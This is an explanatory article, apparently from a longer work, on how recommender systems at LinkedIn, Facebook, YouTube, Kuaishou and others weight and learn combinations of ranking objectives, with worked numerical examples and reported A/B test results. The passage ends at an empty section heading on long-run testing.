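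By 2015 Agarwal was at LinkedIn and tested the approach on live visitors. In *Constrained Optimization for Homepage Relevance*, Agarwal, Chatterjee and colleagues describe a homepage slot that could show one of about ten promotions, such as an invitation to import an address book or endorse a colleague's skills. Endorsements got far more clicks, but the company valued imports more. The team tried to get product managers and executives to say how much each promotion was worth relative to the others, but found it easier to agree on how much traffic each should receive. They therefore set a minimum number of impressions or clicks for each promotion, based on what it had received under the old hand-written rules.

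Apart from a small term that spreads impressions more evenly, a promotion's score was

score = μ + (1 + ξ) × predicted CTR

where μ is the multiplier for its floor on impressions and ξ the multiplier for its floor on clicks. The two floors have quite different effects. Take a promotion with a predicted CTR of 2% for one visitor and 0.5% for another. With μ = 0.05 and no click floor, it scores 0.070 and 0.055. With ξ = 2.5 and no impression floor, it scores 0.070 and 0.0175. An impression floor lifts the promotion almost equally for everyone, so the cheapest way to meet the floor is to show it to people who rarely click on anything.

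In the live test with impression floors alone, the promotion with the largest share of impressions had a CTR 13% lower than under the old rules, because the system showed it mostly to less engaged visitors. Adding click floors fixed this, and overall CTR rose by 51.3%, compared with 43.8% for impression floors alone. The old rules used the same order of priority for everyone, so much of both gains probably came from personalisation.

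Not all the floors were met. In a replay of logged data, every promotion got its required impressions, but in the live test with click floors, one promotion's clicks fell by 61% and another's by 10%. These two promotions often had nothing to show, which the optimisation didn't account for. A team that relies on floors needs to check them in live traffic.

The approach has spread to other kinds of ranking. Liu, Brill and colleagues (2025) turn several business objectives at the job site ZipRecruiter into one objective with constraints, which makes the balance easier to adjust (*Multi-objective ranking for job marketplace optimization*). Momma, Garakani and Sun use multipliers in training Amazon's search ranking because the parameters that engineers had been tuning by hand affected the objectives only indirectly (*Multi-objective Relevance Ranking*).

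### Searching for weights

If the team has neither an exchange rate nor a floor, it can search for the weights that maximize an overall measure, such as the share of people who return. The Indian company ShareChat, where Jeunen and colleagues work, used to do this by hand. Engineers calculated which weights made the score correlate best with retention, then adjusted them over several rounds of A/B tests. Jeunen and colleagues say this method is effective because it measures live results directly, but that it is slow and costly.

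A grid search tries every combination of a few values for each weight. This is reasonable for one or two weights but quickly becomes impractical with more. ShareChat combines nine predictions. Only the ratios between weights matter, so one weight can stay fixed, but trying five values for each of the other eight would still require 5⁸ = 390,625 combinations.

Bayesian optimisation needs far fewer tests because it uses the results so far to choose each new one. It fits a smooth surface to those results, with a margin of uncertainty that widens away from the tested weights. Suppose the best weights so far raised the overall measure by 0.5%. A nearby setting has a predicted gain of 0.5% with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, and a distant one has a predicted gain of 0.2% with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The expected improvement over the current best, counting a worse result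 as zero, is 0.04 points for the nearby setting and 0.08 for the distant one. The method would therefore test the distant setting, although it will probably turn out worse than the current best.

A/B tests are noisy, so the setting that looks best may just have been lucky. In 2018, Facebook described a version that allows for noise in both the objective and the constraints, and used it to tune a ranking system. LinkedIn also automated the search for its feed. KDnuggets' *Autotuning for Multi-Objective Optimization on LinkedIn’s Feed Ranking* describes a "click weight" that trades articles and job suggestions, which people mostly just click on, against posts that start conversations. Before the search began, the team settled part of this tradeoff by adding a constraint that held use of articles and job suggestions constant, partly because infrequent visitors rely on them.

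Jeunen and colleagues replaced the series of tests with one experiment. For three weeks they gave 4.5 million users randomly varied weights and recorded what each person did. They could then estimate the results of weights they had never deployed by counting users more heavily if their random weights were close to the proposed ones.

For example, suppose 900 users are split evenly between like weights of 8, 10 and 12, and 60%, 61% and 63% of them return, respectively. To estimate the return rate at a weight of 12, the team could use only the 300 users who had that weight, which gives 63%. It could also include the users at 10, counting each as half a user, which gives (300 × 63% + 150 × 61%) ÷ 450 = 62.3%. The second estimate is slightly biased but is as precise as a simple average over 540 users. When nine weights vary at once, hardly anyone has exactly the proposed combination, so the team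 has to include users with similar combinations.

Engineers often give each user random weights, drawing each one uniformly from a range around its current value. With eight weights, only about 17% of users (0.8⁸) have every weight within the middle 80% of its range, so most of the data come from drastic changes that nobody wants to make. Jeunen and colleagues recommend a normal distribution, which keeps more users near the current weights.

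A search over so many combinations is likely to find one that looks good by luck. The method therefore picks the weights with the best lower confidence limit instead of the best estimate. Return rates were still too noisy to be useful. The confidence interval for the new weights included gains of up to 300%, which no ranking change could produce. The team switched to a more sensitive metric built from past A/B tests, and the new weights then looked significantly better.

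It compared them with the hand-tuned weights in two 14-day live tests. The first covered 6.4 million users and applied one set of weights everywhere. The second covered 10 million users on another short-video platform and used weights learned separately for each of the app's feeds. The table gives 95% confidence intervals.

| Measure | One set of weights | Separate weights per feed |
| --- | --- | --- |
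| Users who return the next day | −0.05% to +0.07% | +0.01% to +0.25% |
| Time on the platform | −0.07% to +0.34% | +0.08% to +1.14% |
| Heavy users | +0.07% to +0.30% | −0.07% to +0.51% |
| The metric the weights were chosen to raise | +0.04% to +0.27% | +0.03% to +0.51% |

The method raised its target both times, against weights that engineers had already tuned repeatedly, which is good evidence that it works as a search. The evidence on retention is weaker, since next-day returns rose clearly only in the second test. Separate weights for each feed may explain that better than the learning method does, and a team could set those by hand. (YouTube's system goes a step further and keeps updating its weights automatically.)

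### Ranking weights are not loss weights

Multi-task models also have loss weights, which determine how much each prediction's error counts during training. People often confuse them with the weights in the ranking score.

*ReAlign* (Yan and Li, 2025) combines hand-set and learned weights. People choose the ranking weights to reflect each objective's importance to the business. In training, objective k adds e⁻ˢLₖ + s ÷ 2 to the total loss, where Lₖ is the objective's own loss and s is a number the model learns for that objective.

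Setting the derivative with respect to s to zero gives e⁻ˢ = 1 ÷ (2Lₖ), so each loss weight is inversely proportional to the size of the loss. If watch time has a loss of 2 and likes have a loss of 0.1, their loss weights are 0.25 and 5. Likes get 20 times as much weight in training purely because their loss is smaller, so it would be a mistake to use these figures as ranking weights.

Doubling a ranking weight doubles that behaviour's contribution to the score. A loss weight sets how heavily training penalises errors in predicting the behaviour, so doubling it doesn't change what the best prediction is. If 2% of viewers like a video, the best prediction is still 2%. The shared layers may adapt more to likes, however, which can make that prediction more accurate and others less so. When a model outputs only one final score and learns it from several losses at once, the loss weights also act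 as ranking weights, because there is no later step for setting the trade-off.

### Letting the gradients choose

Some methods recalculate the loss weights at every training step. They start from each loss's gradient, which lists how fast that loss rises as each model parameter increases. Moving the parameters against one loss's gradient reduces that loss but may increase another.

Suppose a model has two parameters, the click loss has gradient (5, 0), and the satisfaction loss has gradient (−2, 1). Adding them gives (3, 1). After a small step against this sum, each loss falls in proportion to the dot product of the sum and that loss's own gradient. The click loss falls by 3 × 5 + 1 × 0 = 15 units. For the satisfaction loss, the dot product is 3 × (−2) + 1 × 1 = −5, so that loss rises by 5 units.

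Multiple-gradient descent looks for the weighted average of the gradients that is as short as possible. Here that puts 0.3 on clicks and 0.7 on satisfaction:

0.3 × (5, 0) + 0.7 × (−2, 1) = (0.1, 0.7)

A step against this direction reduces both losses by 0.5 units. Clicks improve far more slowly, but improving one objective doesn't worsen the other. When the shortest average is zero, no small step can improve every objective, and training stops, possibly at a point on the Pareto front.

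The point it reaches depends on where training started, not on what the business wants. Xiao Lin and colleagues at Alibaba addressed this in 2019 with a Pareto-efficient method for online shopping, where the objectives were clicks and sales. They set a minimum for each weight and looked for the shortest average that respected the minimums. In the example, a minimum of 0.4 on clicks would give (0.8, 0.6), so the click loss would fall by 4 units and the satisfaction loss would rise by 1. Training with different minimums yields several points on the front, so people still make a value judgement when they set the minimums and when they choose one of the points.

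These methods also need a lot of computing resources. *Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale* (2023) finds that memory is the main bottleneck and that resource use grows with the number of tasks. The weights these methods compute are hard to reuse in another training run.

The extra computation often brings little benefit. Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022), in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, added the losses together, used standard techniques to keep training stable and prevent overfitting, and matched or beat the complex methods. They suggest that many of those methods work partly by preventing overfitting, which can be done with less computation. *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?* (2022) reaches a similar conclusion on language and vision tasks, but only for well-chosen weights, and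 its grid search for them took too much computation for ordinary use.

Yang, Ikemura and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid that search with *AutoScale*. They found that good fixed weights tend to give the tasks gradients of similar size, so their method uses measurements such as gradient size to choose the weights, then trains with a plain weighted sum. They report consistently better performance across a range of datasets.

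One theoretical objection to weighted sums of losses is that they can miss points on the front. *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (2023) identifies a common failure, "gradient disagreement", in which no weighted sum reaches some of those points. This is the same problem as with policy 3, but inside a neural network. It doesn't contradict the experiments, because a method can miss parts of the front and still match other methods at the points those methods reach. Most of the experiments were also not on recommendation systems. Still, a ranking team has little reason to begin with the methods that need more compute, especially as separate ranking weights can set the trade-off after training.

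### Facebook's points for comments and anger

A search can find the weights that score best on a measure, but people have to choose the measure. Facebook's 2018 change is unusually well documented because Frances Haugen, a former product manager, disclosed internal papers about it.

In late 2017, people were commenting, liking and resharing less on Facebook. The company responded with a metric called "meaningful social interactions" (MSI), and had just over a month to decide how much each interaction should count. *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, Metz's 2021 article for CNN, gives the scale for early 2018. A like earned 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned 5, a reply to an event invitation earned 15, and a "significant" comment, message or reshare earned 30. A comment was significant if it had at least five different words or similar units. Facebook could multiply the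 points by 0.5 for members of the same group and by 0.3 for strangers.

Facebook based the weights partly on surveys of more than 69,000 people in five countries about which feedback they found meaningful. It also used experiments in which some posts got a few more likes or comments, to predict how much more people would post. These experiments measure what keeps people posting, which matters to Facebook, but they provide little evidence of whether readers gain from the conversation. Jenna Burrell of the research group Data & Society told CNN that the surveys also seemed not to cover the content of the posts and comments.

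A friend's photo might have 40 likes and 2 significant comments, and a political article might have 10 likes, 10 angry reactions and 6 significant comments.

| Rule | Photo | Article |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early 2018 points | 40 + 60 = 100 | 10 + 50 + 180 = 240 |
| "Angry" worth nothing | 100 | 190 |
| 2018 points, article's interactions all between strangers | 100 | 72 |

In this invented case, the discount for strangers changes the order, but removing the points for anger doesn't, because most of the article's lead comes from comments. This fits Facebook's surveys, which found that people cared more about whom they interacted with than about the type of interaction.

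Hagey and Horwitz (2021) report in the Wall Street Journal investigation *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* that tests in August 2018 showed the change largely working as intended. The decline in comments slowed and the number of daily users mostly improved, while time on the platform fell, as the company had predicted. (Metz cites a 2019 internal note that lists time spent looking at the feed among the measures that rose, so the documents may describe different measures or periods.) But in surveys that summer, many users said the quality of their feeds had declined.

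The benefits also varied by place and faded over time. By April 2018 the new metric was reducing daily use on Android phones in India, and by September Facebook had given 11 countries a mix with more video. In early 2019 its ranking team concluded that optimising for MSI no longer increased the number of visits.

Creators adapted, as models of clickbait predict. Jonah Peretti, the head of the publisher BuzzFeed, complained that divisive posts were spreading while self-care articles and animal stories struggled. A Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had shifted its posts from 50% to 80% negative. BuzzFeed and the party had an interest in blaming Facebook, but Facebook's own data scientists also concluded that the change had "unhealthy side effects" on politics and news.

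One part of Facebook's ranking score, "downstream MSI" (meaningful social interactions), raised posts that people further along a chain of reshares were likely to share or comment on. In early tests, reducing it for civic and health posts cut the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020. According to an internal memo, Mark Zuckerberg was open to testing a wider change but would not launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". Any wider change to the weights would therefore be judged partly by a metric calculated with the existing weights.

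The weight on the angry reaction changed in several steps.

| Period | Weight of "angry" (a like = 1) | Other emoji reactions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early 2018 | 5 | 5 |
| Later in 2018 | 4 | 4 |
| Early 2020 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Autumn 2020 | 0 | 1 or 2 |

One employee had warned before the launch that a weight of 5 might favour controversial posts over agreeable ones. In 2019 Facebook's data scientists confirmed that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news, according to a Washington Post report relayed by Nieman Lab (2021). The company still dropped a proposal that year to treat the emotions differently. The Hill's *Facebook formula gave anger five times weight of likes, documents show* quotes a staff member explaining that "the voice of caution won out". Staff were wary of judging which emotions were worth more,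 although keeping the weights equal was also a judgement that an angry face was worth as much as a heart.

In July 2020 the team was choosing between a weight of 0 and 0.5 for "angry", and asked the communications department which was "more externally defendable". It chose 0. Company data scientists found that users then saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, and were just as active. Nieman Lab gives no figures for these effects.

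Activity may have held up because angry reactions were a small part of the total. The magazine Reason points out that "love" also had extra weight and people used it 11 billion times a week, compared with 429 million for "angry". With equal weights, "angry" supplied less than 4% of the points from those two reactions. It would have mattered mainly on the posts that attracted it, often the ones the company was worried about.

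Cutting the weight also worked where demoting posts had failed. Facebook sometimes halved the score of a post its systems classified as bad, but a few posts scored as high as a billion, and half of that was still enough to reach the top of a feed.

Facebook disputed much of the criticism. Spokesman Andy Stone said a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, and that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before social media. A spokeswoman told CNN that MSI was not a "sea change", because likes, comments and shares had already counted, and that the company had run three tests of the scale before launch. Asked about anger, another spokeswoman, Dani Lever, said Facebook was still working to understand which content creates negative experiences, including posts with a disproportionate number of angry reactions, so that it could reduce the distribution of that content.

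Lars Backstrom, the Facebook vice president in charge of feed ranking, said that people will exploit any optimisation to some extent, and that the company had a team to limit the damage. In August 2021 the company announced that it was gradually expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts. Backstrom said that for sensitive subjects such as politics, the drawbacks of relying on engagement outweighed the benefits.

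## Learning the combination from long-run outcomes

Every term in a hand-built formula adds a weight to search for. As Wu and colleagues point out, this makes it hard to add an input, change an objective or use a more flexible formula. A single set of weights for everyone also ignores differences in how people use likes and follows. YouTube, Kuaishou and others have therefore replaced the formula with a model that takes the predictions as inputs, usually along with facts about the viewer, and outputs the ranking score.

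Learning how to combine the objectives is difficult because no log records whether a video was the right one to show. A click model, by contrast, can learn from recorded clicks. Engineers have tried training on substitutes such as the total reward over the following hours or days, comparisons between reactions to videos in the same list, agreement with each kind of behaviour separately, and whether the person comes back. Whichever they choose, they still have to judge what matters, but they do so when they choose the training target instead of when they set the weights.

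### YouTube's Learned Ranking Function

YouTube's Learned Ranking Function (LRF), a small model with roughly 10,000 parameters, replaced a formula that engineers had tuned using Bayesian optimisation. YouTube launched it first on the watch page, which recommends videos alongside the one playing, and later on the homepage and in Shorts.

The target for each page is the sum of the rewards that follow it, with later rewards counting for less. The main reward is satisfaction with what the person watches. If a reward loses a tenth of its weight with each further page, and the next three pages bring 2, 0 and 5 units of satisfaction, the total is 2 + 0 + 0.81 × 5 = 6.05. Learning from the rewards that follow one's own decisions is called reinforcement learning.

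The LRF connects this total to individual videos with a cascade model. In this model, a person starts at the top of the list and, at each video, clicks with probability p_click, leaves the page with probability p_abandon, or otherwise moves down to the next video.

Leaving has a value too, because someone who leaves the watch page may find something good on the homepage. Most earlier work on ordering whole lists counted it as zero. The LRF estimates it and subtracts it from the value of a click, and the difference is the lift. If a click leads to 7 units of satisfaction and leaving would have led to 4, the lift is 3. The value of a page is then

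value of leaving + sum over videos of (chance of a click on the video × its lift)

and Wu and colleagues prove that the best order sorts videos by

score = p_click ÷ (p_click + p_abandon) × lift

The fraction is the share of people stopping at a video who stop because they clicked on it. Take two videos:

| Video | p_click | p_abandon | Lift | p_click × lift | LRF score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
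| A | 0.10 | 0.05 | 3 | 0.30 | 2.00 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.20 | 3.5 | 0.70 | 1.75 |

Click probability times lift would put B first, but the page is worth more with A first. A then contributes 0.10 × 3 = 0.30, and the 85% of people who go on to B contribute 0.85 × 0.20 × 3.5 = 0.595, for a total of 0.895. With B first, the total is 0.70 + 0.60 × 0.10 × 3 = 0.88, because B drives a fifth of people away before they see A. (If the page had room for only one video, B would be the right choice.)

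The general proof uses the same comparison. Let a and b be the click probabilities of two neighbouring videos, x and y their chances of stopping the person either way, and L and M their lifts. Putting the first video ahead gives aL + (1 − x)bM, and putting the second ahead gives bM + (1 − y)aL. The first total is larger when yaL > xbM, or equivalently when aL ÷ x > bM ÷ y. Any list that breaks the rule contains two neighbours in the wrong order, and swapping them improves it.

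The proof assumes that what happens after a click depends only on the video clicked, and that people read from top to bottom. The second assumption is less obviously true of a grid of thumbnails than of a column.

YouTube trains the model in stages. The model first learns the value of leaving from pages that people left. It then learns the lift from clicked videos, fitted so that the lift plus the value of leaving equals the observed reward. It learns the two probabilities from all pages. The second stage has a weakness because nobody observes what a person who clicked would have done otherwise, so the model has to compare them with similar people who left. If people with a free evening click more and also watch more afterwards, the model attributes some of the effect of the free evening to the video. YouTube puts a random candidate at the top of a small share of lists, but this only randomises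 what people see and leaves them to choose whether to click.

The live tests lasted on the order of weeks and measured long-term satisfaction with a metric of YouTube's own.

| Change | Effect on satisfaction | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First LRF (CTR × lift) instead of the tuned formula | +0.21% | +0.04% to +0.38% |
| Cascade fraction instead of CTR | +0.66% | +0.60% to +0.72% |
| Value of leaving set to zero | −0.46% | −0.49% to −0.43% |
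| Lift predicted directly, instead of as the difference between two predictions | +0.12% | +0.06% to +0.18% |

Accounting for people who leave produced three times the gain of replacing the formula. In the third row's test, the watch page's own contribution to satisfaction rose by 0.2% while total satisfaction fell, so a team judged only on its own page would have launched the change.

For example, suppose leaving is worth 4 units. Video C has a cascade fraction of 0.8 and a lift of 1, and video D has 0.4 and 3. Multiplying the two gives 0.8 for C and 1.2 for D, so D ranks higher. If the model treats leaving as worthless, a click on C appears to be worth 5 and a click on D 7, and C ranks higher, with 4.0 to D's 2.8. Ranking C first keeps more people on the page, but many of them would have done nearly as well elsewhere.

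The LRF is "long-term" only in a limited sense, because it learns from the past few days of behaviour and its target excludes effects that take two months to appear. The metric in the tests is also close to the reward the model trains on, so the tests are good evidence that the method raises its target but weaker evidence about satisfaction measured in other ways.

### Weights that update themselves

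YouTube also has secondary objectives to protect. The LRF predicts a separate lift for each and combines them:

score = p_click ÷ (p_click + p_abandon) × (lift₁ + w₂ × lift₂ + …)

At first the weights were fixed, and the trade-off shifted whenever engineers changed something else. Suppose predicted lifts in satisfaction and in a secondary objective are uncorrelated and both have a standard deviation of 1. Suppose also that the actual secondary reward has a correlation of 0.2 with its own predicted lift and none with the predicted satisfaction lift. If the secondary objective has a weight of 0.5, the combined lift has a correlation of 0.5 × 0.2 ÷ √1.25 = 0.089 with the secondary reward. If a better satisfaction model then raises the standard deviation of its predictions to 2, the correlation drops to 0.1 ÷ √4.25 = 0.049. The secondary objective loses nearly half its influence even though no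 one changed its weight.

People can solve this by setting a minimum correlation for each secondary objective instead of a fixed weight. This minimum works like a floor under clicks. The system repeatedly finds the weights that meet the minimums while changing the main ranking as little as possible. In the example, it would raise the weight from 0.5 to 1, which restores the correlation of 0.089. The system measures the correlations on the randomly promoted videos, because the existing ranking selected the others.

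This change reduced the effect of one alteration to the model's architecture on a secondary objective from 13.15% to 1.46%. That may matter more to a working team than another fraction of a per cent of satisfaction, because the team can compare two models without wondering whether one did better only by doing worse on another objective.

### What YouTube has published since

A year later, the same team extended the idea in *ACT* (Chang, Wu and colleagues, 2025), which replaces the correlations with a direct estimate of each secondary metric. For a small fraction of requests, YouTube picks two candidates at random and shows them in prominent positions. To test a set of weights, the system scores each recorded pair and averages the metric over the higher-scoring videos. If the higher-scoring videos from the same pairs collected 30 likes under one set of weights and 36 under another, the second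 set should produce roughly 20% more likes. The system then chooses the smallest weights that keep every metric above its floor, and repeats the calculation regularly, for example daily.

In a live test, the team deliberately used a model known to depress one metric. The metric fell by 13.40% with a fixed weight and by 2.25% with automatic weights. The smaller drop is still nearly three times the 0.8% by which routine retraining moves the metric. Across 100 past A/B tests, the offline estimate for this metric had a correlation of 0.82 with the live results.

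Deciding what the reward should be is the harder problem, and YouTube has begun to automate part of that too. *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes agents built on Google's language model Gemini 2.5 Pro. One agent analyses the logs, rewrites the code that defines the reward and trains a ranker on it. Another decides which versions get live traffic. Engineers supply the initial idea and review the results. The agents compare rewards by how well the ranker's predictions match some desirable behaviour, such as long watches, and then by live metrics. They can't use training loss, because a reward based on clicks alone is easier to predict than one that includes satisfaction and would usually have the lower loss.

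On the watch page, the agents added a factor for whether the person is actively engaging with the site. This raised the YouTube-wide metric by 0.05% and the page's metric by 0.17%. In two weeks they also found new values for four existing parameters of the reward, which raised the two metrics by 0.05% and 0.21%. Engineers had tried for several months to improve both at once without success. The page-level gains need the same caution as in the LRF tests, since one architecture change raised the page's metric by 0.12% with no detectable gain for YouTube as a whole. Wang and colleagues also report no repeat tests to rule out changes that appeared to work by chance.

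*Learning to Alleviate Familiarity Bias in Video Recommendation* (2026) describes a further change, this one to the inputs. The correction makes YouTube's predicted satisfaction scores less biased towards what a person already watches. With this correction, content new to the viewer took a larger share of watch time, while total watch time stayed level or rose slightly.

### Kuaishou's ensemble rankers

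Kuaishou took a different route to the missing label. Its model, EMER, which He and colleagues describe, learns from two kinds of comparison.

The first compares reactions within a single request. A video that someone both liked and shared should rank above one they only liked, which should rank above one that got no positive reaction. If video i did better than video j, the pair adds

loss = ln(1 + e^(sⱼ − sᵢ))

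where the s values are the model's scores. The loss is 0.31 if i leads by one point and 1.31 if it trails by one point.

Only videos that people saw can have reactions, and most of those get none, whereas a request has about 500 candidates. The second kind of comparison therefore uses the multi-task model's predictions, which exist for every candidate. For each behaviour separately, the video with the higher prediction should get the higher score. Since the behaviours often disagree, EMER adjusts how much each one counts in training:

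loss weight = ranking quality under the previous model ÷ ranking quality under the current model

If ranking quality for likes has fallen from 0.60 to 0.50, likes get a weight of 1.2. If ranking quality for watch time has risen from 0.60 to 0.75, watch time gets a weight of 0.8. This weighting keeps any behaviour from being abandoned, but it doesn't account for how many minutes of watch time a like is worth.

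EMER also changes what it means to predict a like well. Offline gains in interactions had turned into losses in live use, and He and colleagues blame the time that videos take up. Suppose a person has 20 seconds and there are three candidates:

| Video | Watch time | Chance of an interaction | Chance per second |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 20 s | 0.8 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 10 s | 0.7 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 5 s | 0.4 | 0.08 |

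Sorting by the chance of an interaction puts video 1 first, which takes up the whole session and yields 0.8 interactions on average. Sorting by the chance per second shows videos 3 and 2, which together yield 1.1 and leave five seconds unused. EMER therefore divides each interaction prediction by predicted watch time.

The table compares EMER with Kuaishou's old formula in two parts of the app, and adds a version without the division by time.

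| Measure | EMER, first part | EMER, second part | First part, no division by time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time in the app | +1.39% | +1.20% | +1.24% |
| Video views | +1.04% | +3.00% | +1.00% |
| Likes | +0.44% | −0.27% | −1.65% |
| Follows | +0.21% | +0.38% | −7.95% |
| Comments | +0.70% | +0.64% | −6.66% |
| Shares | +0.33% | +1.04% | −10.83% |

Kuaishou's seven-day retention measure also rose, by 0.196% and 0.133%. These are big gains for a mature app, and the last column strongly supports dividing by time. But the example assumes that session length is fixed, and sessions grew. Every type of interaction grew more slowly than time in the app, and likes fell in the second part. If the interaction figures are totals, people interacted slightly less per minute than under the old formula.

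Training with fixed loss weights instead of automatically adjusted ones raised watch time by 1.69%, more than the full model's 1.54%, but comments fell by 7.4% and shares by 8.1% compared with the old formula. He and colleagues tried many hand-tuned weights, but none worked as well as the automatic ones.

A second Kuaishou team trains directly on rank consistency. Xia, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Multi-objective Ranking Ensemble in Recommender System*, work on live-stream shopping, where about one impression in a thousand leads to a purchase. For each behaviour they want the final score to place the impressions where it happened above those where it didn't, which is what AUC measures. AUC jumps when two items swap places and is flat otherwise, so ordinary training can't climb it. They start from an equivalent formula based on ranks, counted from the bottom:

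AUC = (sum of the positives' ranks − n(n + 1) ÷ 2) ÷ (n × m)

where n is the number of positives and m the number of negatives. With five items and positives at ranks 3 and 5, this gives (8 − 3) ÷ 6 = 0.83, and indeed five of the six positive-negative pairs are in the right order. They then replace the ranks with a smooth approximation and train the model to raise the sum of the AUCs for purchases, follows, likes, comments and long views.

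In a five-day test against a model trained to classify each behaviour, purchases rose by 2.6%, comments by 3.0%, likes by 1.7%, follows by 0.5% and watch time by 0.3%. A reinforcement-learning version, rewarded with the same AUCs, raised purchases by 1.5% but lowered comments and watch time slightly. The paper gives no confidence intervals, which is a particular problem for purchases because they are rare.

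Each AUC in the target has a weight of 1, so the ordering of likes matters as much as the ordering of purchases. The printed formula also compares impressions across different people, so a model can raise its AUC by giving frequent buyers higher scores on everything, without changing anyone's list. The target doesn't measure long-run outcomes either, since its labels come from a fixed waiting period after each impression.

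### Reinforcement learning for retention

Tencent and Kuaishou had earlier tried to learn the combination from later outcomes. *Multi-Task Fusion via Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term User Satisfaction in Recommender Systems* (Zhang, 2022) treats a session on a Tencent short-video platform as a series of decisions, each of which affects the next. Suppose one way of combining the predictions earns 10 points now and 2 on the next page, while another earns 8 and then 6. A greedy system would choose the first because it earns more now. A reinforcement learner with a discount of 0.9 would choose the second because its total is 13.4, compared with 11.8 for the first. Tencent's system learned mostly from a fixed batch of logged data, because experimenting on live viewers is expensive, and then explored promising alternatives online. Its reward was a hand-designed measure of how long people stayed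 and how active they were.

A year later Kuaishou made retention itself the goal. Cai, Zuo and colleagues (2023) explain in *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* why ordinary training struggles with this goal. A user returns, or doesn't, after dozens of videos over many requests, and there is no obvious way to divide the credit among them. Reinforcement learning doesn't need the credit divided in advance, because it estimates the value of each decision from users' later returns to the app. Kuaishou launched the system throughout its app and reported lasting gains in retention and daily users.

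Others have simplified the problem. *Impatient Bandits* (2025) describes a Spotify recommender for podcasts and music that combines two predictions: the chance that a person will briefly engage with a show or album if it appears, and the number of days in the next 60 on which they will return to it. Tying returns to a particular show solves much of the credit problem, but this works less well for short videos, which people seldom watch twice. Pinterest keeps its ranking models and adds predictions of what follows an impression, including deeper sessions, negative reactions and use of the site for something new. According to *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026), these predictions improved engagement and retention metrics in A/B tests.

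Reinforcement learning can also help with shorter-term goals. *GRADE* (2025) compares two ways of learning personalized weights in Kuaishou's marketplace search, each tested against the old formula for two weeks. Supervised training raised CTR by 0.73% and conversion by 0.03%. Reinforcement learning raised CTR slightly less, by 0.60%, but raised conversion, the more valuable outcome, by 1.19%.

### Rewarding whole lists

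The LRF's proof lets YouTube score videos one at a time. That doesn't work if videos affect each other, for example if a third clip about a match is duller after two others. Kuaishou picks six videos from 120 candidates, which allows about 2.6 trillion ordered lists. The usual approach is to generate lists with several models, then use a reward model trained on real feedback to pick the best one.

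*GoalRank* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead uses the reward model to set training targets for a single large ranker. The method collects 8 to 20 lists for the same person, predicts the reward of each, and converts the rewards into target probabilities. For three lists with predicted rewards of 10, 12 and 14, subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives −1.22, 0 and 1.22. Exponentiating and rescaling these values gives targets of 6%, 21% and 72%. The ranker learns to produce lists with those probabilities. In a test of at least two weeks, it raised time in the app by 0.15% and effective views by 1.2% compared with a production system that used dozens of proposal models.

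The ranker inherits the reward model's mistakes. Zhang and colleagues tested this by replacing half of the reward signal with random noise. The ranker's hit rate fell from 70% to 64%, still above the best rival's 56%. But random noise does less harm than consistent errors because it averages out over many lists. If the reward model always overrated long videos, the ranker would learn to overrate them too, and this test wouldn't reveal it.

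Several 2026 designs try to make the list reward more informative. Yan and Li multiply each item's value by the chance that the person scrolls that far, much as the cascade model does. Removing that factor lowered ranking quality more than merging all the objectives into one prediction did, though they tested only on logged data. Pan, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *FlexRec*, object that one reward for a whole list doesn't show which placements were good. They credit each item according to how the reward would change if it swapped places with each item below it. Suppose a viewer likes only the second of three items, and the three positions are worth 1, 0.63 and 0.5. Swapping the first item with the second would gain 0.37 and swapping it with the third would gain nothing, so the first item gets the negative of the average, −0.18. Swapping the second item with the third would lose 0.13, so the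 second item gets +0.13. *Learning Generative Ranking Policies for Whole-Page Optimization* (2026) likewise evaluates each possible next item by the complete pages it leads to.

### The price of a learned combination

With a weighted sum, anyone can see from the weights how many minutes of watch time a like is worth. With a model like EMER, that exchange rate varies between viewers and isn't written in the code. When likes fell by 0.27% in one part of Kuaishou, nobody had chosen that loss. Engineers can estimate the rate by raising one prediction slightly and measuring how the score changes, but changing the rate usually means retraining the model on a different target. Zhang and colleagues concede that their single ranker adapts less easily to new business objectives than the system it outperformed, and Kuaishou put a mixture of the two into production. The LRF is a reasonable compromise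 because its few weights on objectives stay visible, even though the lifts they multiply come from a neural network.

The results then depend mostly on how the reward is defined. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Ranking Utility Tuning in the Ad Recommender System* (2025) describes how Pinterest's advertising team tested several rewards with the same learner. One version rewarded estimated revenue alone. Adding predicted clicks, with the same weights for every type of campaign, slightly improved the conversion rate, but it remained below the baseline. Results improved when each type of campaign had its own reward. The team was therefore still setting weights by hand, but in the reward instead of the ranking formula. Wang and colleagues count about 100 signals and combinations that could go into YouTube's reward, and warn that a ranker can get better at a badly defined reward while satisfaction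 falls.

Delayed returns are hard to learn from, and predicted returns are only as good as the predictor. *Dual-Rerank* (2026) uses a reward network to estimate long-term satisfaction because live feedback is delayed, then corrects the estimate with real clicks and long views. That correction grounds the short-run part in observed behavior, but clicks can't be used to check whether the long-run estimate is right. Pan and colleagues give less weight to rewards when the predictions are uncertain, which makes training more stable but means the model learns less about unusual items.

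Nearly all the live results come from the companies that built the systems and defined the metrics, and companies rarely publish failed launches. Comparisons between versions of one system are more trustworthy than the headline gains because a company has less to gain from exaggerating them. YouTube, for example, had no obvious reason to exaggerate what happens when it ignores the value of leaving. Outsiders can check the mathematics and rerun tests on public logs, but they can't check the effect on viewers. As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes of an earlier YouTube system, observing a reward requires showing a real video to a real user.

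## Testing whether a change helps in the long run

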